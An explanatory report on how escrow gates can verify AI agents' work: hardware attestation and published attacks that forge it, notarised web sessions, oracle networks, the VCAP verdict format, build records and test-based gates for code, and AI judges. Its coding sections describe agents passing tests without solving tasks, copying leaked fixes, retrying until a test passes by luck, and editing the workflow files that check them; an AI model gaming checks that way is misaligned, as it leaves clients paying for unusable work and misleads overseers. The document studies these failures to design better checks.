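Suppose the travel agency can collect its fee only if Hotel Aurora has reserved a room. The gate receives a message m confirming the booking, with the hotel's signature, and the verifier sees nothing except these bytes. If the hotel signs the same message without reserving anything, the verifier gets the same input and must give the same answer:

> V(claim, m, signature) = accept, whether or not Aurora has reserved a room

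A better verifier can't fix this. Running the gate on a server with internet access doesn't help much either, because looking up the booking on the hotel's website just produces another message from the hotel. A bank transfer is a change in the banks' own records, so a gate outside the banks can only check what somebody reports about them. The client is the best witness to the delivery of the invoice table, but would gain 200 USDC by denying it.

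A signature narrows down who could have made a statement, but the parties still have to ask how the signer knows whether it is true, what the signer would gain by lying, and who else could use the key. Song objects to signed receipts from an AI provider because they come from the party whose cheating the client wants to detect. To be useful, the signer must be outside the provider's control.

### From measured code to a signed report

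One possible source of signed statements is the provider's own processor. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) runs a program in encrypted memory and is meant to stop even the computer's owner from reading or changing what happens inside. Intel's versions are called SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Some Nvidia data-centre GPUs have a similar mode. The hardware can also sign a report identifying the program it loaded, a process called *remote attestation*.

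Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, describe how a smart contract could use such reports for language models. In the invoice job, their procedure would go like this:

1. *Measurement.* The processor hashes the program as it loads. The resulting digest is the program's measurement.
2. *Private input.* The client encrypts the scans so that only the protected program can decrypt them.
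3. *Execution.* The program decrypts the scans, loads the model and produces the table.
4. *Report.* The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the value H(scans) ‖ H(table) ‖ nonce. H is a hash function, ‖ means "followed by", and the nonce is a one-time number that stops the provider from reusing an old report.
5. *Check.* The gate follows a chain of certificates from the report's signature up to the chip maker's root key. It also looks for the measurement in a list Ω of approved programs.

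> accept if and only if the signature leads to the vendor's root key, the measurement is in Ω, and the hashes and nonce belong to this job

The measurement covers the program, but a model's weights are normally a separate file that the program loads later. Chan and colleagues treat the measurement as identifying the model. That works only if the measured program contains the hash of the right weights and loads only weights that match it. Without that check, the provider could run the approved program with a smaller model.

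Somebody also has to decide which measurements belong in Ω. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, points out that attestation proves what code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the approved program misreads a 7 as a 1, the report on the resulting table is still valid. Every update also changes the measurement, so Ω needs constant maintenance, and connecting a measurement to source code that people have read requires a record of how the program was built.

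Attestation is attractive because it adds little overhead. Chan and colleagues cite about 15% for Nvidia's H100 GPU, whereas FlashProve's zero-knowledge proofs take more than 70 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. If the model's work on the invoices cost 20 dollars, attestation would add about 3 dollars. However, the 15% figure comes from earlier work, and Chan and colleagues' own benchmarks are simulations. The H100 is also no longer Nvidia's newest design, so a provider should measure the overhead on its own hardware before quoting a price. Song writes that the method ties the provider to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

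### Forging a report with physical access

A client who relies on SEV-SNP has to trust AMD, its firmware and several standard cryptographic methods. *AMD SEV-SNP* adds that the client must also trust whoever physically hosts the machine not to tamper with the hardware. In a market for agents, that host may be the provider, the party that attestation was meant to keep honest.

Earlier research put the cost of equipment for such tampering at around 170,000 dollars. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did it for under 1,000 dollars with second-hand parts. They placed a device called an *interposer* between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's older SGX for personal computers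 varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection to extend the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

From a fully updated Intel machine, they extracted the key that certifies its attestations. They could then sign reports about any program on any computer, without a protected environment running. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum Research forum, describes a forged report full of nonsensical measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level. The attack also worked against a smart contract that checks Intel reports on a test network. Comparing the measurements with Ω would have exposed this forgery, but a forger can just as easily copy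 an approved measurement.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (September 2026) presented an attack that requires about $159 in parts, one brief visit to the machine, and control of the server's system software. Their interposer makes the memory silently discard some writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, they used this to replace the recorded measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a trusted program. Intel's software then issued a valid report containing the false measurement.

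This is in one way worse than a stolen key. After a theft, the vendor can revoke the key's certificate, but in DDRop the key never leaves the machine and the normal signing process produces the forged report. A stronger memory-protection setting, which Intel had recommended as a defense against some earlier interposer attacks, blocks parts of DDRop but not the forged measurement.

The chip makers consider these physical attacks outside what their products promise to prevent. Intel left its earlier position on physical attacks unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. Intel, AMD and Arm had given much the same reply to Battering RAM, another interposer attack, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel and AMD repeated it for DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack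 bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel cannot repair the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. But AMD has made at least one exception, listing updates in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* against a different attack that needs physical access, even though it calls that attack out of scope too.

The vendors' position is consistent with their published documents. But a gate that accepts a valid report from any machine, regardless of where it is, relies on a protection the vendors say they don't offer.

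### Forging a report with software alone

Vendors do take responsibility for attacks that don't require physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed "Fabricked", an attack that lets a malicious cloud host forge AMD reports by interfering with how the machine starts up. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time on the tested processors and that AMD has listed firmware updates for several generations.

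Updating a processor's firmware doesn't always make its signed reports trustworthy again. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed from which a chip derives its signing keys. New firmware gives the chip a new signing key, but the seed stays the same, so an attacker who has copied the seed can calculate the new key and forge reports that the machine runs the latest firmware.

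An attacker who can lead a client to the wrong machine doesn't need to forge an attestation report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covers research on connections that combine attestation with ordinary web encryption. A client could check the report of a genuine server and then send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. In the invoice job, the scans could go to someone else even if the report were entirely true.

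### Finding out where the machine is

All of the interposer attacks require someone to open the server, which is hard in a guarded data centre and easy in the provider's own office. The attestation doesn't show which of these places the server is in. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) identifies this gap, pointing out that the reports contain no evidence that the machine's surroundings prevent the attacks that vendors treat as out of scope. A gate would also need a signed statement about who has custody of the machine.

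The Ethereum Research post compares what the large cloud companies provide. Its author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on such hardware. A TDX report from an ordinary protected machine at Google has no Google signature confirming where the machine is, and the author could start Google's published firmware at home and get a report that looks the same. Microsoft does sign a statement that a machine runs in its cloud, but the underlying hardware report measures Microsoft's software layer, not the customer's program. Amazon's Nitro produces a single Amazon-signed document that a smart contract can check directly. However, Nitro isn't a hardware TEE and doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

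Intel has published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. This would let smaller hosting companies provide the same kind of evidence, but according to the post, the format is optional and its tools have not been released yet.

With all of these, the client has to trust the cloud company. That is reasonable if the client would rather trust Microsoft than an agent provider it has never heard of. Attestation therefore works best when the provider rents its machines from a company that has a reputation to protect.

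Giving the same job to several operators, as in refereed delegation, helps catch a false result but makes a leak more likely, because any operator with a copy of the invoices could disclose them.

Chan and colleagues add random checks in case the hardware fails. A smart contract would select about 1% of batches, and the provider would have to produce a zero-knowledge proof for one request in each. A forged attestation is no help with that proof. But a 1% chance of detection needs a large penalty behind it. If G is the gain from faking a whole batch and L the deposit that the provider would lose, cheating doesn't pay when:

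> 0.99 × G < 0.01 × L, or L > 99 × G

A provider that could save 10 USDC by cheating would need more than 990 USDC at stake, unless somebody else is also likely to rerun the work and notice.

### Proving what a website sent

Most hotels and banks don't run agents' software in a TEE, but they do have websites. An agent could log in to a bank's site, open the page that lists a transfer and send a copy to the gate, but it is difficult to prove that the copy is genuine.

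TLS, the encryption behind almost every website, doesn't let an agent prove to others what a bank's server sent. When a connection opens, the server uses a signature to prove its identity. After that, both sides protect their messages with shared secret keys. The agent can be sure that a message came from the bank, because only the bank and the agent have the keys. But the agent could use the same keys to write a false page and protect it exactly as the bank would, so others can't rely on a recording of the session.

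TLSNotary gets around this by keeping the complete keys from the agent until the agent can no longer change the page. It adds another party, the *notary*:

1. The agent and the notary open the connection together, and each holds only a share of the session keys. They use *multi-party computation*, which lets them calculate with the combined keys without showing each other their shares. To the bank's server it looks like an ordinary visit.
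2. The agent requests the page. The notary helps to process the encrypted traffic but never sees the readable text.
3. The agent commits to what it received while it still lacks the keys it would need for a forgery.
4. The notary signs a record containing this commitment and details of the connection, which allow others to check the server's identity.
5. The agent reveals only the parts that the gate needs, such as the amount and date of the transfer, and keeps the account balance hidden.

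Some similar protocols place the notary on the network path between the agent and the website. The notary records the encrypted traffic, and the agent later uses a zero-knowledge proof to show what part of it contains. This takes less work during the session, but it fails if the agent can interfere with the traffic between the notary and the website.

A successful proof shows that the named server sent these bytes in this session, but the information in them may still be false or may later change. A bank's page may list a transfer that the bank later reverses. The travel agency's agent could reserve three refundable rooms, prove that the booking site lists them, collect its 300 EUR once the visa arrives, and cancel the rooms the next morning. To prevent this, the contract needs to require proof that the booking can't be cancelled, or pay only after the stay. Pages that the agent can edit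 are even weaker evidence, and a page from a site that belongs to the agent's operator is no better evidence than the operator's own word.

The agent and the notary each hold a share of the keys and could together forge a page, so the client shouldn't accept a notary that the provider picked. A gate that runs on a server can act as the notary itself, but a smart contract can't, because its share of the keys would be public.

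### Combining several reporters

Another approach is to combine answers from several reporters, as an *oracle network* does. Each computer in the network, called a node, looks up the same fact and signs its answer. The network then passes one combined result to the smart contract.

For numbers, the usual method is to take the median. Suppose a contract owes 200 dollars in ADA and needs the exchange rate. Seven nodes report these prices in dollars:

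> 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.51, 0.52, 5.00, 5.00

The average is 1.79, so two bad reports would cut the payment to less than a third of the right amount. The median is 0.51. If f nodes are faulty and the network has at least 2f + 1 nodes in total, the median can't fall outside the range of the honest reports, so seven nodes can tolerate three faulty ones. This is because at least f + 1 reports are at or below the median and at least f + 1 are at or above it, so each group includes at least one honest report.

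For a yes-or-no fact, the contract can require agreement from, say, four of the seven nodes. (Some networks let people vote on disputed facts, which brings in deposits and incentives.) If each node is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least four of them are wrong is:

> 35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³ + 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.0002

That is about 1 in 5,200. But if all seven nodes read the same website that is wrong 5% of the time, the network is wrong about 1 time in 20, even though every node works correctly.

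*Proof-gated Escrow System*, a hackathon project by Husain built with tools from the oracle company Chainlink, holds public funds in a smart contract and releases them when the recipient proves that the work is done. Husain wants to prevent corruption in government payments and describes the system as having no human approver and no middleman. When the recipient submits a proof, oracle nodes call a verification service and agree on its answer. Their agreement protects against a node that misreports the answer but not against a wrong answer from the service, so whoever runs the service effectively decides who gets paid. The project runs on a test network, with the full process in simulation.

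The shared source can be harder to spot when nodes use websites with different names that all copy their prices from the same exchange. Sometimes there is only one source. Many exchanges trade ADA, so a network can compare their prices. But only Hotel Aurora and its booking system can confirm whether it has reserved the room, so asking through seven nodes doesn't provide independent confirmation.

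### VCAP and the signed verdict

Bookings and finished tables therefore tend to need a service that checks the particular job and signs a verdict. Stone (2026) proposes a common format for such verdicts in *VCAP* (Verified Commerce for Agent Protocols). SwarmSync.AI, where Stone works, published the proposal as an Internet-Draft, and version 02 dates from September 2026.

A marketplace holds the client's money while the provider works. After delivery, it sends the job to a verifier, which might be a program that opens web pages, an AI model or a person. The verifier assembles a *proof bundle*, the record that supports its verdict, and returns a signed message called the verification callback. The marketplace pays the provider if the callback's `passed` field is true and refunds the client if it is false.

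The signature covers seven fields:

> verification_id, negotiation_id, escrow_ref, passed, proof_hash, verifier_key_id, completed_at

`proof_hash` is the SHA-256 digest of the proof bundle. Changing the verdict, attaching it to a different job or swapping the bundle would invalidate the signature. In an early version, the verifier and marketplace shared a secret, so the marketplace could have forged the verifier's authentication code. Public-key signatures prevent this and let anyone with the public key check who gave the verdict.

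A verifier's signature doesn't let anyone check whether its verdict is right. Suppose the client wants a web page with all 10,000 invoices, and the agreed test is that the page contains the text "10,000 invoices". VCAP's standard text test checks only for that phrase, so a page with the phrase but none of the invoices would pass. The verifier could correctly report `passed` as true and sign it. A careless verifier could also sign without opening the page.

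Stone requires verifiers to list their actions in a log. Stone's March version explains how to chain the entries together, with each hash covering the current action and the previous hash:

> hash_n = SHA-256(action_n ‖ hash_(n−1))

Hashing the log exposes later changes to it. It doesn't show that the logged actions took place, because a verifier can invent the whole log and compute correct hashes for it.

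The provider can also influence the test. Its delivery message contains "verification hints" that specify what the verifier should check, and no rule requires the marketplace to compare them with the hints agreed at the start. One optional field, `auto_approve`, skips the automated check, so a marketplace that follows it without asking the client would be paying the provider based only on the provider's own statement. A safer implementation would finalize the test when the money goes into escrow and ignore later hints.

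Stone recognises a conflict of interest when the marketplace also runs the verifier, because the marketplace can influence who gets the money. The draft recommends letting the client and provider agree on an independent verifier but doesn't require it. Marketplaces must define a way to contest a verdict, but the escrow has no waiting period between verdict and payment. A released payment is final within the protocol, so a client who later wins a dispute would have to recover the money some other way.

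If the verifier doesn't answer within the time limit, 30 minutes by default, the money stays in escrow and a human reviewer decides. This is fairer than ERC-8183, where the client eventually gets a refund if no one responds, or Masumi, where the seller gets paid. But Stone sets no deadline for the reviewer, so the money could stay there indefinitely.

Version 02 of VCAP is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and has no working group behind it. Its intended status is "informational", so VCAP wouldn't be an internet standard even if the IETF published it, although the abstract calls it an open standard. The draft expires on 8 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

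### Comparing the signers

For a gate that accepts signed statements, a leaked key can do as much damage as a dishonest signer. VCAP recommends that verifiers change their keys at least once a year, but someone who steals a key needs only minutes to approve a job with it. The parties should agree in advance on how to notify the gate that a key is no longer safe, and on what then happens to the money the gate holds.

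| Kind of statement | What it establishes | Who must be trusted | What happens if a key leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message signed by the bank or hotel | Someone with its key made this statement | The bank or hotel, to report truthfully | The thief can invent transfers or bookings until the gate stops accepting the key |
| Hardware attestation | A machine with a certified key reported loading a particular program | The chip maker, the machine's host, and whoever approved the program | With one machine's key, the thief can sign reports about any program until the vendor revokes the certificate; with the vendor's root key, the thief can certify any number of fake machines |
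| Notarised web session | A particular server sent these bytes | The notary, not to collude with the agent; the website, for the content | With the notary's key, the thief can sign records of web sessions that never happened |
| Report from an oracle network of seven nodes | Enough nodes signed answers that support the result | At least four of the nodes, and the sources they read | Up to three keys can't push the median outside the honest range; four keys can set the result |
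| VCAP callback | Someone with the verifier's key gave this verdict on this job | The verifier, and the marketplace that holds the money | The thief can sign verdicts on open jobs at every marketplace that accepts the key, unless another login check stops the message |

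## Tests and build records as proof of finished software

A gate can check software more easily than a hotel booking because the finished work is a file that a program can run. Most coding agents already work behind a gate that blocks them from changing or deploying a company's software until the tests pass, the reviewers approve and a signed record shows where the software came from.

Suppose the client in the invoice job wants a script that loads the finished table into its accounting system and offers a coding agent another 200 USDC to write it.

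### One change from pull request to deployment

The client keeps its code in a *repository*, which stores every version (or *revision*) of the files. The agent can't write to the main version directly. On GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, its script would go through these steps:

1. *Pull request.* The agent proposes its edits as a pull request, which others can read before the edits enter the main version.
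2. *Tests.* GitHub runs the repository's *workflows*, scripts that build and test the code. Workflows can have access to passwords, so if the agent is GitHub's own, Copilot, they wait until a person approves them. Administrators can waive this, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).
3. *Review.* The repository's rules can require a number of approvals. Whoever asked Copilot for the change can't supply one of them, so GitHub tells users to find another reviewer.
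4. *Merge and build.* The edits enter the main version. A build platform turns that revision into a *container image*, a package with the script and everything it needs to run, and signs a record of how it did so.
5. *Admission.* The client's servers run Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. An *admission controller* checks the record before Kubernetes starts the image.

The rule in step 5 is another version of the release rule:

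> start the image if and only if a record with a trusted signature contains the image's digest, and the repository and builder in that record are the expected ones

The digest connects the steps. Without it, the client could test and review one script and then deploy another.

The build record usually follows two specifications. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) describes what the record should contain and how well the build platform must protect it. The in-toto specification provides the format, which is a signed statement about a file identified by its digest. According to SLSA, in-toto also defines procedures for checking other kinds of statement.

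To set up the admission rule, GitHub tells administrators to install the Sigstore Policy Controller, specify which signatures it should trust, and enable the policy for a section of the servers. A section without the policy would start any image. GitHub's *Enforce admission policies with artifact attestations in Kubernetes using OPA Gatekeeper* (2025) describes a second controller, which can also require a list of the software's components or a custom attestation. The client could use this controller to require a signed statement that the script passed its tests.

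GitHub warns reviewers to be especially alert to changes in workflow files. Those files determine which tests run, so an agent that edits them is changing how its own work is checked.

### What each record proves

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passed test | The code gave the expected result in the tested cases | All other cases |
| Recorded approval | An authorised account approved this revision | Whether the reviewer read the code and judged it correctly |
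| Build record | A platform reported building this file from this revision with this workflow | Whether the source is safe, and whether someone interfered with the build |
| Component list | The producer reported these components | Whether the list is complete and the components are safe |

The strength of a build record depends on the platform that signed it. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above Level 0. At Level 1, a record exists but is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted platform creates and signs the record, which protects against changes made after the build. Level 3 also protects the build while it runs, by preventing builds from influencing one another and keeping the signing key away from the code being built. GitHub rates its standard process at Level 2, and its *Using artifact attestations* recommends shared, reusable workflows for reaching Level 3.

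Even a Level 3 record doesn't show that the code is good. SLSA's scope excludes code quality and producers who deliberately write malicious software. A package's level also doesn't cover its dependencies.

SLSA's *Source* sets separate levels for reviews. The highest requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. An agent's authorship doesn't count towards the two, so a script it writes would need two human reviewers. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot", meaning automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. This exemption suits a program that copies files between repositories better than an agent that may follow instructions it finds in a scanned invoice.

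Since September 2026, GitHub has let administrators count an approval from Copilot's code review towards the number of approvals a pull request needs, according to the company's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default. With it on, a repository that requires one approval could accept a script that one AI system wrote and another approved, without any person reading it.

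GitHub dismisses an approval from Copilot or a person when new edits arrive, and SLSA requires reviewers to approve the final revision. Otherwise an agent could get a harmless script approved and then replace it.

Organisations can also add their own properties, such as "tested", to a source record. SLSA then requires the repository to enforce the test on every revision labelled "tested". But the organisation decides what "tested" means, and one trivial test would satisfy the rule.

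### Malicious packages with valid build records

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a family of open-source tools for web developers. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers ran their code inside TanStack's real release process and used its credentials to publish. The build records had valid signatures and contained the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a gate using the admission rule above would have accepted all of them.

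Several news reports said the packages had Level 3 records. SLSA's maintainers dispute this, because npm, the registry where the packages appeared, provides only Level 2. They say a Level 3 platform would have isolated the builds from one another and blocked this route. The maintainers have an interest in saying so, but the Level 3 requirements do rule out the interference that the attackers relied on. The maintainers also acknowledge that those requirements wouldn't have fixed the misconfigured workflow that first let the attackers in.

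TanStack's own tests caught a problem during the release, but by the time the workflow runs failed, the attackers' code had already used the publishing credential to publish the packages. Tests can't block a release if the code being tested can access the credential used to publish it. It is safer to keep that credential in a separate system that uses it only after the tests have finished.

InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers, and has since tightened its release process and acknowledged that it needs better internal monitoring. SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes a package, which could have shortened the exposure by hours. The attack reached other companies the same day, including Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* says that outside investigators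 found no evidence of tampering with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

A client can get stronger evidence from an independent rebuild. Somebody else builds the same revision on separate machines and compares the results:

> H(published package) = H(rebuilt package)

A mismatch would have exposed the TanStack packages, because the malicious code entered during the build. But the comparison works only when the same source always produces identical bytes, which many build processes don't ensure. It also can't detect malicious code already in the source. Harness' *ChainDrop npm Worm Shows Why Valid Provenance Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an attack of that kind from August 2026, again with valid build records. Harness sells software-delivery tools and was working from early public reports, so this case is less certain than TanStack's.

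### Tests that reject correct work

Even when nobody has tampered with the build, the gate still depends on its tests. The provider may go unpaid if a test rejects correct work, and the client pays for faulty software if a test accepts it. Most of the evidence on how often each error happens comes from *SWE-bench*, a set of coding problems that AI developers use to compare models.

Each SWE-bench problem is a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a set of edits. A program then runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other checks that everything else still works. The model never sees the tests. Engineers tried to exclude problems with unfair tests from SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems.

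They missed many. In February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the code that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function by the name `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that used another name failed.
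- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI picked 138 problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't pick may contain more.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that set too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the 731 public problems were broken. AI agents under human supervision had identified 200 broken problems, and human engineers had identified 249. OpenAI has a reason to look for faulty problems, since its own models lose points on them, but an independent audit also found many.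 That audit, a forum post titled *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable problems at 15 to 24%.

The same problem would arise with the import script if the client's test called a function named `load_invoices` but the job description never gave that name. An agent that named the function `import_table` would deliver a working script and not get paid.

### Tests that accept unfinished work

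OpenAI's first audit could reveal little about this error because it started from problems that models failed. The second audit looked for tests that check too little of the requested feature and so can let an incomplete patch pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro, about 69 problems, while the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. Both figures are probably too low, since reviewers saw only the 286 problems that an automated filter had flagged.

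METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared tests with the judgment of the people who maintain the software in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that their projects had accepted. They were not told which patches came from AI.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, and maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. If the import job ran on the same terms, and the agents' patches were like these, the client would pay about 400 USDC in total for each script it could use as delivered.

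Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, which may matter little for a script that a client runs once. More seriously, some patches broke other parts of the software or didn't solve the reported problem at all, even though they had passed every test.

METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while human developers usually revise their patches. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. They also ignored missing tests in the patches, which favoured the AI. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. Maintainers' scores seemed to rise more slowly than test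 scores, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the models that led the field at release.

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected correct patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid patches for one problem, or 3.7%. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%, which is the share of problems whose tests could reject a correct patch. METR counted only problems where the tests had actually done so, and a patch that fails an unfair test may still be wrong. METR's sample of 27 problems is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

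### Passing without solving the problem

An agent can sometimes pass tests by reusing an existing fix instead of writing its own. SWE-bench problems come from public projects, so the official fixes are on the web, and OpenAI found that models from several companies could reproduce some of them from memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models had copied fixes from the projects' histories.

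Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, measured how much looking up existing fixes raises an agent's score. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports that in one setting, 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions used a fix that the agent had looked up. When Cursor removed the history and restricted web access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 of the original 87.1 points (0.63 × 87.1), but the score fell by only 14.1 points, so the agent could probably have written a passing patch itself in most of those cases. Some of the drop may also come from losing access to ordinary documentation. Copying a correct fix isn't necessarily a problem for a client, but nobody has published a finished version of this client's import script, so a benchmark score that relies on looked-up answers overstates how well an agent will do on the job.

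An agent that passes the test without doing the task is worse for the client. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by giving agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so every pass counts as a violation. This avoids a problem with ordinary tests, where a pass looks the same however the agent achieved it.

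### Hiding and protecting the tests

The client can start by denying the agent write access to the tests and the workflow that runs them. The gate should load both from a copy that only the client controls. This stops the agent from weakening a test, but the agent can still write a script that handles only the tested cases.

The client can also prevent that by hiding the test cases, as it could with the answer key of 100 invoices. Hidden tests still miss problems they don't check for. In METR's study, SWE-bench's tests were hidden from the models, but maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

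Hiding everything also makes unfair rejections more likely, as with `get_annotation`. The client should therefore publish the names and file formats that the tests rely on, and hide only the invoices and expected results. If it commits to the hidden material before work starts, as with the answer key, it can't switch to a harder test after seeing the script.

The number of attempts needs a limit too. Suppose a faulty script has a 2% chance of passing by luck, for example because a test gives inconsistent results. If the attempts are independent and the agent can submit 50 times, the chance of at least one pass is:

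> 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

An agent can make 50 attempts in an afternoon, whereas a human contractor rarely would. Feedback on each failure would help it even more.

### Generating more cases

The client can have a program generate thousands of test cases instead of writing each one by hand. For the import script, the program could create random invoices, import them, read them back from the accounting system and compare them with the originals, so it would not need a list of expected answers.

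If the script mishandles a fraction q of invoices, the chance that n randomly chosen invoices all pass is (1 − q)^n. With q = 1% and n = 300:

> 0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

If the script handles 300 generated invoices in a row correctly, that is fairly good evidence that it mishandles fewer than 1% of such invoices. In a table of 10,000, that still allows up to 100 errors. This holds only if the generated invoices resemble the real ones. If the generator never produces a credit note with a negative total, no number of passes will show whether the script can handle one.

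An AI model can also write the tests, but it may misread the job description in the same way as the agent that wrote the script. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the AI-assisted review reported less than half as many problems with inadequate tests as the human engineers did, which is some reason for caution. But that review used AI to judge existing tests, and models may be better at writing new ones.

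### Specifications and a sample of reviews

A proof against a formal specification covers every input rather than a sample. As with the compression program proved correct in Lean, the agent could prove that the import step preserves the total of every possible invoice, including negative ones. This is worth the effort for a small, critical piece of code with a precise purpose. A proof wouldn't have addressed METR's complaints about code quality, since nobody has formally defined what code a maintainer finds acceptable. The invoice proof would also depend on a correct description of the accounting system.

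For everything else, the client needs somebody to read the code. A company that receives hundreds of patches from an agent can have maintainers examine a random sample. If half of the passing patches were unacceptable, as in METR's study, a sample of five would almost certainly include at least one:

> 1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%

The company would soon learn that its tests were too weak. Finding rarer faults requires far larger samples, and reading five patches doesn't fix the others.

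Reviewing a sample of patches is more reliable for judging the tests than for deciding whether to pay for one patch. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human patches, all of which their projects had previously accepted. If payment for each patch had depended on one of those reviews, the developers of the rejected patches would not have been paid for them.

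## Human and AI evaluators, bonds and disputes

Suppose the client in the invoice job offers another 200 USDC for a four-page report on where it overspends. A program can check that the report's totals match the table, but not whether its advice is good. Somebody has to read the report and decide whether the agent's operator gets paid.

| Who decides | Reason to choose them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
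| The client | Knows best what it wanted | Can keep the report and refuse to pay |
| A named person or firm | Has expertise and a name to protect | Costs too much for small jobs, and may favour whoever sends it more work |
| A fixed AI model with a fixed prompt | Is cheap and fast, and both sides can try it before signing | The provider can rewrite the report until the model approves it |
| A panel of people or models | One careless member can't decide alone | Members may make the same mistakes |
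| A court of token holders | Neither side picks the judges | Is slow, and a few large holders may control the vote |

Using several judges helps only if their errors are independent, as with the nodes of an oracle network. Three judges that run on the same model could all approve the same bad report.

### An expert whose verdict counts as the truth

Ciliberto and colleagues call the judge in their contracts an *expert*, and both sides agree to treat its recorded verdict as the truth. In the travel contract, the expert was the model that rated hotels, but a human reviewer could do the same job. A pending assessment doesn't count as proof, so the agent can't book a hotel while it waits for the rating.

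The recorded 8 for Hotel Aurora shows that this procedure gave that rating based on this evidence. The agent's formal proof that the stored rating is at least 7 doesn't show that the family will like the hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write a description that earns a poor hotel a good rating. They suggest testing the expert on borderline and hostile examples, fixing what evidence it receives, and limiting repeated attempts.

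That limit needs careful wording because the Airlock reuses a verdict only for the same hotel and the same evidence. If one extra photo counts as new evidence, the agent can keep adding photos and asking again until a bad hotel gets a 7 by luck, like a coding agent that keeps resubmitting a faulty script.

Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the AI judges in their proposed markets, subject to strict performance assessments. This would keep the provider from running its own judge. Somebody would still have to define good performance, which researchers usually measure by how often a judge agrees with people.

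### How often AI judges agree with people

Raw agreement can make a useless judge look good. If 90% of reports deserve approval, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

> κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that approves everything gets a kappa of 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

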